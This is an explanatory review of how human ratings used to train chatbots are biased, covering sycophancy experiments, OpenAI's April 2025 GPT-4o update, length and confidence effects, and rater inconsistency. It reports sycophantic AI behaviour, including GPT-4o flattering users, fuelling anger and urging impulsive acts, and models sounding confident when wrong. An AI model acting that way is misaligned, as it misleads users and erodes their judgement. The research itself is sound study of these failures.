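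Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people in the United States and published them in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. An earlier preprint with the same title reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The *Science* version added an experiment on whether it matters who seems to have written the reply.

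In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a reply that approved of the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like. The other told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all the replies.

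The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. People recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated the reply and themselves on seven-point scales, with trust scored from 0 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version compared with the critical one.

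| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
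| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval from the AI raised its quality ratings by roughly 9% to 15%. It had a larger effect on people's view of the dispute. Those who read an approving reply felt more justified and were less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

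Most people did not seem to discount the approval as flattery. They often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as people described the critical model that way. Participants rated a reply's quality 0.64 points lower when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

In the live chat, the critical model condemned users whatever had happened, and nobody had established who was at fault in their conflicts. Some participants may therefore have rated it lower because its criticism was unfair. Unfairness can't be the whole explanation, because approval raised quality ratings more than in the live chat when participants imagined disputes in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

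The experiments also compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, without a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approving. The difference in ratings may therefore come more from dislike of criticism than from liking praise. Either reaction would push a model toward approval if a developer trained it on comparisons between approving and critical answers. A more important limitation is that each participant saw only one version. A rater who sees both answers side by side may notice what the approving one left out, such as the other person's point of view, which the sycophantic replies mentioned less often. The effect on preference comparisons could therefore be smaller than these ratings suggest.

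### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025, and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May.

The update combined the extra reward signal from users' thumbs ratings with other changes, including fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

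Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not test for it before releases. It launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

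The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the reversal does not show which changes caused the problem.

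OpenAI's explanation fits what Cheng and colleagues later found, but the company published no figures to support it. It called its account an early assessment and did not report results from training the model without the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

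The trial with users was a poor safeguard against flattery. If people click thumbs-up on flattering answers, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and the model will score better in a trial that counts the same kind of clicks. The expert testers were more useful here because they were not rating the model on how much it pleased them.

### A kind answer and a blunt answer of equal accuracy

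Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to comment on her cover letter, which doesn't mention a qualification that the job advertisement requires. A blunt answer points this out and warns that the employer will probably reject her. She prefers a kind answer that first says, truthfully, that her opening paragraph is clear, and then gives the same warning.

This is a real preference if she was asked which answer she would rather receive and both leave her with the same understanding of the letter. Tone is part of what makes advice useful to her, so a developer who treated her choice as an error would be substituting its own taste for hers. In the experiment that varied tone, Cheng and colleagues found that warmth did not significantly affect how justified people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply approved of them had a large effect on both. So it seems possible to deliver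 an unwelcome verdict kindly without weakening it.

The same choice is a distortion if raters were asked which answer is more accurate. The two are equally accurate, so raters as a group should split evenly. If 65% of them choose the kind answer, the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1 gives it a lead of 0.62 points, and the developer will mistake a difference in manner for a difference in accuracy.

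Her preference can also mislead the developer when the two answers contain the same facts but she takes in less from one of them. Praise at the start may lead her to think the missing qualification is a small matter. The developer could check by asking readers of each answer what they would change in the letter. If 90% of those who read the blunt answer mention the qualification and only 60% of those who read the kind one do, the kind answer conveys its warning less well, even though every sentence in it is true.

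What she believes about the praise also matters. If the chatbot compliments every letter it sees, she can't learn anything about hers from the compliment. She may like the answer because she thinks she earned the compliment, and like it less once she learns that everyone gets one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences might change if they could see the sycophancy, but did not test this. She would probably still prefer a gentle manner even if she knew the chatbot was gentle with everyone, since she can enjoy courtesy without taking it as a judgment of her work.

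Another check is to ask for the rating again later, because a user who clicks thumbs-up straight after reading doesn't yet know whether the advice was any good. If she still prefers the kind answer after hearing from the employer, there is little reason to call her choice a distortion. OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o incident included a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

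Training on a genuine preference for kindness can still have bad effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that when most users in a dataset are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn to agree with users who are wrong. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

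## Why confident, long and polished answers are rated higher

Confident wording, length and tidy formatting can make an answer seem better than it is, just as a warm tone can. They can have this effect even on raters who have no personal stake in the answer.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression of one quality to raise a person's judgement of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who coined the term, reported in 1920 that people's ratings of individual traits followed their general feeling about the person they were rating. A bad impression can also lower the other ratings, which psychologists call the horn effect.

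When people judge AI outputs, the halo effect often involves swapping a hard question for an easier one. Suppose a rater has to say which of two answers about a drug interaction is more accurate. Finding a reliable source and checking each claim against it might take her ten minutes. She can see in a few seconds that answer B is fluent, has clear headings and states its conclusion confidently. If she picks B for those reasons, she has judged its presentation but reported that it is more accurate, perhaps without noticing.

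A reader can reasonably like a clear layout, just as she can like a kind tone. This becomes a halo effect when the headings change her view of something unrelated, such as whether the dose is right.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included one of four hidden style instructions: to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic; to use complex, technical language; or to use words suited to a child.

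This produced 1,500 answers, which online workers judged in pairs. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked the kinds of error it contained, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The hidden instructions might have changed how many errors the answers contained as well as how many the raters noticed, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

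| Style requested | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The pattern was similar for misreporting the source text, which raters marked in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers marked in 19.3%.

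Raters did not place the same trust in complex language. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones.

If the researchers' 300 answers were spread evenly, they checked about 60 in each style and found factual errors in at most about 15 of each. With so few errors, chance could explain why they found more in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but it is much less likely to explain why raters missed around nine-tenths of the errors in assertive answers. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table leaves refusals out, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

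Raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read a prompt and two answers and look for seven kinds of error, so most can't have looked up many facts.

### What a single score leaves out

In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues tested which errors lower an overall quality score. One group of workers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another scored the same outputs by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error lowered the score.

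Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. This is partly reasonable, since a refusal gives the user nothing and an answer with one false detail may still be useful. But a false statement cannot lower the score if the rater does not notice it. Four of the ten types of error had no measurable effect on the score. These were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't show that raters would ignore them.

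An attention check in the same study gives more direct evidence of a horn effect. The researchers showed some answers next to the wrong prompt, and raters scored these lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. The wrong prompt does not make an answer's facts less true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked these answers as having more factual errors and as contradicting themselves more often. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then assumed it had other faults, though some may have misunderstood the categories.

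Hosking and colleagues also found a strong correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score. This probably overstates the effect of tone, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and an answer may be persuasive because it is good.

### Confident wording in later experiments

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied confidence and length separately in answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and only GPT-4o is clearly newer than those in the earlier study. In the main experiment, 179 people read a question and the model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each answer began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", followed by a long explanation,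 a short one or none.

People's estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence for all three models. The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so the rise came from the wording, not from differences in accuracy.

In a separate experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing. People scored about 59% to 60%, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

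Most of these people knew little about the subjects. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time. The effect may be smaller on expert raters, because an expert who can spot a mistake has less need to rely on tone.

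### Length and formatting

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations also made people more confident that an answer was right. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on that measure with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference too small to be meaningful.

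Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers only up to a certain length, beyond which the answers became repetitive and scored lower.

Length also predicts people's choices between much newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on the choices people make during their own conversations with chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Users chose an answer that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the alternative only 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer 67% of the time. Almost nine in ten of these users had a degree, so educated people show this preference too.

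Users also favoured answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate the wait with deeper thinking. But these figures come from ordinary use, where the slower or longer answers may also have been better. Steyvers and colleagues varied length deliberately, so their study gives stronger evidence that length itself affects judgement.

### Correcting leaderboards for style

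Public leaderboards try to remove the effect of style with a statistical correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group behind Chatbot Arena added four style terms to its Bradley-Terry model:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two models. Each z is the difference between their answers in one feature, either length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages. Each γ measures how much that feature affects votes. The regression can estimate the scores and the γs together from all the votes because the same model's answers are sometimes longer than a rival's and sometimes shorter. The leaderboard then ranks models by s alone, which estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

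Differences in style are relative to the size of the answers. For length, the calculation starts with:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled each feature to make their γs comparable. Length had by far the largest γ, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models had equal scores and the same formatting, an answer one rescaled unit longer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

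The correction changed some rankings a great deal. These are the overall ranks from August 2024, where models can share a rank:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

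A year later, Scale AI applied a similar correction that also accounted for loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when the correction covered only formatting.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has since extended the method to tone. Its *Sentiment Control* added terms for emoji and for how positive an answer sounded, as judged by an AI model. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

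These corrections can discount real differences in quality. If a long answer wins because it explains a step that the short one skipped, the regression may attribute the win to length and lower the model's score. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The corrections also have no term for confident wording, so any votes it wins still count towards a model's score.

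The effect of style also depends on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it made the ranking without the style correction the default for search. A correction estimated from ordinary chat may therefore not suit other kinds of work.

### When confidence and length are useful clues

Relying on confidence, length and polish can be reasonable. A longer answer to a how-to question may include a warning that a shorter one omits. Confident wording is useful if the model uses it more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

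Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The second always sounds confident.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, confident | 56 | 9 | 86% |
| First model, hedged | 14 | 21 | 40% |
| Second model, confident | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Second model, hedged | 0 | 0 | – |

A rater who cannot check the facts benefits from trusting the first model's confident answers. If she compares one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones, picks the more confident one and guesses when they sound equally confident, she will be correct 75% of the time. With the second model, the same rule makes her correct only 50% of the time. If she accepts every confident answer, she accepts nine wrong answers from the first model and 30 from the second.

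The rule misleads her when she compares the two models. Suppose the first model gives a right answer and the second gives a wrong one. 80% of the time, both answers sound confident, so she guesses and is wrong half the time. The other 20% of the time, the right answer is hedged and she picks the wrong one. Overall, she prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time, and the first model loses votes because it sometimes hedges.

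How confident a model sounds can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and include a phrase showing how sure they were. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases, and about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate however sure they sounded, and 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers were wrong. Models rarely include such phrases unless asked, but they can seem sure without them. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on plain statements than on explicitly confident ones.

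Training may contribute to this, since *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that RLHF pushes models towards confident answers, likely because raters find them more helpful. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that newer models still struggle to use different phrases for different levels of internal confidence, and that the meaning of a phrase can shift with the task and its difficulty.

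Hedges can mislead raters too. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes hesitancy based on evidence from hesitancy that is only performed, and finds about twice as much of the performed kind in AI-written text as in human text. A rater who stopped trusting confident wording and instead treated every "perhaps" as a sign of honesty would still be relying on an unreliable clue.

Confidence phrases help people judge answers when the phrases match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in which the two happened to match. People's estimates of the models' accuracy were then closer to the real figure, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could recognise that an answer was doubtful without knowing which one was right.

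## Order, wording and preferences formed while answering

Changing the order of two answers or the wording of the question can change which answer raters choose. How much this matters depends partly on how raters make that choice.

### Two views of a preference comparison

On one view, a rater who has read both answers already prefers one of them, and she reports that preference by clicking. The Bradley-Terry model fits this view because it gives each answer a fixed score and treats a click on the lower-scoring answer as random noise.

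On the other view, she has no preference until she is asked for one. She puts one together from whatever comes to mind, so a different question, or the same question on another day, can lead to a different choice. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

Preference reversals are classic evidence that people construct preferences while answering. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described people who chose A over B when they compared the two directly, but gave B the higher number when they rated each one. People who consulted a fixed score would rank A and B the same way by either method. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes another case, in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not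 exist.

A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry model would score A 1.1 points above B. This becomes a problem when her choice depends on something the developer never meant to measure, such as an answer's position on the screen.

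Each view probably fits some comparisons. If one answer gives a safe dose of a drug and the other a fatal one, a rater who knows the difference will choose the safe dose however the developer phrases the question. She is more likely to form a preference while answering when she compares two sympathetic replies to a stranger.

### Position and sequence

Suppose β is 1 and raters favour whichever answer is on the left by half a point. Answer A is one point better than answer B. Raters then choose A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% of the time when it is on the right. If the developer always puts A on the left, it will estimate a lead of 1.5 points, and adding more raters will not correct the error. If it shuffles the sides, A wins 72% of the time, and the estimated lead is 0.94 points. Each rater is as biased as before, but the bias now favours A about as often as B.

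The item a rater has just judged can also affect her next score. After a very bad answer, she may score a mediocre one generously because it looks good by comparison, or harshly because her last score is still in her mind. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for such effects with autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each judgement in a series is related to an earlier one. If items arrive in random order, the scores of neighbouring items should be unrelated. The researchers found clear evidence of sequence effects in three crowdsourced datasets.

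These effects distort ratings most when all raters see the items in the same order. An answer that follows a terrible one will then get the same undeserved boost or penalty from every rater.

### Anchoring in ratings of chatbots

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value or judgement on a later one. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested it on 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who rated replies from three simple chatbots that the researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. Each worker judged 50 sets of replies for readability and coherence, meaning whether a reply suited the conversation, and could give any number as a rating.

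Some workers also saw an anchor, which was a standard reply taken from the original conversation and given a value of 100 for both qualities. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on the same screen. Each of the four groups had between 18 and 22 people.

| Layout | Average rating, no anchor | Average rating, anchor | Agreement on coherence, no anchor | Agreement on coherence, anchor |
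|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| One question per screen | 61.3 | 69.0 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The anchor moved ratings towards 100 in both layouts and made workers agree more about coherence. Agreement on readability rose from 0.74 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement) when the questions shared a screen, but fell slightly when they did not. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that workers may agree more because the anchor pulls all their ratings towards the same number. A developer who looked only at agreement would usually miss this and conclude that the anchor had improved the ratings.

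A more innocent explanation is that the reference point gave workers a shared unit. On a free scale with no reference point, each worker has to invent her own unit, so one worker's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Once everyone knows that the original reply counts as 100, honest ratings could become both higher and more alike. A cleaner test would fix the ends of the scale for everybody and then show some workers a number unrelated to quality. The researchers also point out that they always showed the number and the standard reply together, so they can't tell which had the effect.

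Like uniform politeness, an anchor that raised every rating equally would not change which of two chatbots was rated higher. But it could mislead a developer comparing this month's ratings with last month's if only one month's raters had seen a standard reply.

### Five ways to ask about the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) studied how question order affects hate speech labels and the models trained on them. They had 917 online workers judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All workers read the same definitions, and the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five screen designs. Each of the 3,000 tweets received labels from three workers in each design.

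| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers who saw the offensive-language and hate-speech labels on one screen applied each label less often than workers in any other design. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When workers went through all their tweets for one label and then went through them again for the other, they applied each label less often if it came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Tiredness may explain part of that drop. When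 workers answered both questions about one tweet before moving on to the next, the order made almost no difference to how often they applied the offensive-language label, but they still applied the hate-speech label 1.4 points less often if it came second.

An earlier study by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a larger effect. Workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The order hardly changed the share they called offensive. The single screen produced the most offensive-language labels in that study but the fewest in the later one, so a developer can't take a correction from one project and apply it to the next.

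Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each design and tested all five versions on the combined labels from every design. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tweets with and without the label, so that guessing scores 50%. The differences were modest. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ran from 68.1% to 70.4%. A model also did no better on test labels from its own design than on labels from the others.

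The experiment can't show which design is best, because nobody has a list of correct hate-speech labels to compare the results with. The majority labels for hate speech from any two designs agreed at between 0.48 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement comes from differences between the designs and some from having different people in each group. Separating the two would require repeating a design with different workers, which the experiment didn't do. The percentages in the table are firmer evidence, since each one averages about 9,000 judgements.

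### Changing choices through wording and training

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change people's answers. Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television gives different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual questions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to use this sensitivity to get raters to choose in the way that the training formula assumes. Their participants compared short paths of a car on a grid, where the car loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Everyone learned these values first, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to care about.

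Even with agreed values, there is more than one sensible way to compare two paths. A participant can add up the points collected along each path, which the researchers call its partial return. She can also judge how good the driving was, by calculating each path's regret:

regret = best total available from the start − (points collected on the path + best total available from its end)

Suppose the car starts ten moves from its destination. Path A makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. Path B makes three moves towards the destination and picks up none. If there are no other coins, the best total available from the start is 50 − 10 = 40.

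| | Points collected | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 13 = 37 | 4 |
| Path B | −3 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 0 |

Path A collects more points, but path B has lower regret. A developer whose formula assumes that people choose the path with more points will misinterpret the choices of participants who chose B because it was better driving.

One experiment changed only the question between groups of nine people. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards points collected. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted them towards regret, but by an amount that could be due to chance. In a version of the game with random events, neither new wording had a significant effect in its intended direction, and one significantly shifted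 choices towards a formula the researchers had not been aiming for.

Training had a stronger effect. Participants learned to calculate either points or regret, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of paths. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training clearly moved choices towards the intended formula. When participants learned the method in one game and applied it in another, the training in counting points still worked, but the training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game wore people out. Participants in that group reported more trouble focusing.

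Training people to count points made their choices fit the formula better, but an AI trained on those choices did worse than one trained on choices from untrained people.

These results are only partial evidence that people construct their preferences, because "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" are different questions, and someone can answer them differently without contradicting herself. The experiment does show that the word "prefer" leaves raters to choose their own criteria. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has the same choice if one is more comforting now and the other will be more useful next week.

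The researchers say they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could check this in the grid game because they had taught everyone the scores. A developer who trains raters to judge chatbot answers can't make the same check, and may replace the raters' preferences with its own. The paths in the game are also very different from what raters judge in ordinary RLHF. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training concerns single answers, for which the two formulas give similar results. They expect their methods to matter more for AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

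### Wu's choice-blindness experiment

If raters form their preferences while answering, they may hold them only weakly afterwards. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's recorded choice has been swapped for another. When Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly swapped people's choices between faces in 2005, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In later studies of moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

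Wu applied the method to preference comparisons with 50 workers on Prolific. Each worker compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, shown side by side in random order. For ten of the pairs, a new page appeared 0.8 seconds after the worker clicked on an answer. It showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain the choice. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one the worker had rejected. The page did not label the answer A or B, and the worker could not see the two answers side by side again.

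The 50 workers had four swaps each, 200 in all, and noticed 18 of them (9%). Thirty-nine workers noticed none. A swap counted as noticed only if the worker wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen. Complaints about the answer's quality did not count. AI models sorted the explanations by what they referred to, and Wu reports that all of these classifications were also checked manually.

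| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the worker had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the answer she had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star", and the worker chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

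### Does a missed swap mean that the choice was arbitrary?

Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that people's preferences are stable. But the swap came after the choice, and to report it, a worker had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts she had picked and be willing to say that the page was wrong. She could have made a good choice without doing either. Someone can compare two insurance policies carefully, choose the better one, and a minute later overlook the wrong policy number on the confirmation.

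The explanations support two accounts. The 42 that drew on the rejected answer look like reasons invented afterwards. The 69 that drew on the chosen answer suggest that those workers remembered why they had chosen it and paid little attention to the page. Including the 18 objections, workers kept to their original choice in 87 explanations, about twice as many as the 42 in which they adopted the substitute. The 71 vague explanations fit either account.

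Some workers may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire at the end. Together with the 11 who objected at least once, 20 of the 50 workers showed some awareness, though a question about the swap may have prompted a few of them to claim in hindsight that they had noticed. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues in which pupil measurements suggested that people can register a swap without reporting it.

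Trust in the interface could also keep people silent. A worker who assumes the software is right may decide that she clicked on the wrong answer. Another may suspect a fault but see no point in disputing it when she is being paid for the task. In a second 2025 study that Wu cites, Marchant and colleagues found that signs of the experimenter's incompetence influenced how often people missed a swap.

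Wu replies that it makes no difference to a developer whether a rater silently noticed a swap, because the same wrong label stays in the data. That would be true if annotation software regularly swapped people's choices, but it ordinarily records what they click, and in this experiment the click was the worker's own choice. The 91% of swaps that went unreported is therefore not an estimate of how many labels in preference datasets are wrong. Wu's companion experiments, which deliberately flipped labels in training data, test how wrong labels affect a model, not how common they are. The finding does suggest that if software mixed up the answers, asking raters to explain their choices would catch few of the mistakes.

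Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that workers missed. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person supplied four and only 11 people made all the objections. The small sample is not the main weakness, however, since even a much wider interval would still mean that most swaps went unreported.

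The choice of answers matters more. Workers agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%, so many of the pairs may have been close to a tie. A worker has little reason to object when a page wrongly shows that she chose an answer she liked almost as much. People might notice far more swaps if one answer were good and the other terrible.

A repeat-choice control would test the stability of preferences directly. Workers would see some pairs again later, with the sides reversed and no swap in between, and the researcher would count how often they made the same choice. Suppose a worker picks A with probability p each time, independently. The chance that her two choices match is:

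p² + (1 − p)²

If her choices matched 90% of the time, p would be about 95%, which is a strong preference however many swaps she had missed. A match rate of 60% would put p at about 72%, a weak preference, and 50% would mean she had none. The two showings of each pair would need to be far enough apart that she couldn't answer by remembering her first click.

The control would be most informative if it compared pairs where workers missed a swap with pairs where they noticed one. It could also show whether the swap itself changed workers' preferences. In a 2014 study of faces by Johansson and colleagues, the false choice carried over into people's later choices. If the same happened with chatbot answers, workers would tend to switch to the answer the page had wrongly shown as their choice. Wu lists the stability of repeated choices as a subject for future work.

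### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues found an approximate repeat test in existing data. In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. The two scores were less than 15 points apart in 547 of 683 such pairs (80%). The researchers also report that the median rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their own pairs, so a minority of raters may have supplied many of the consistent pairs.

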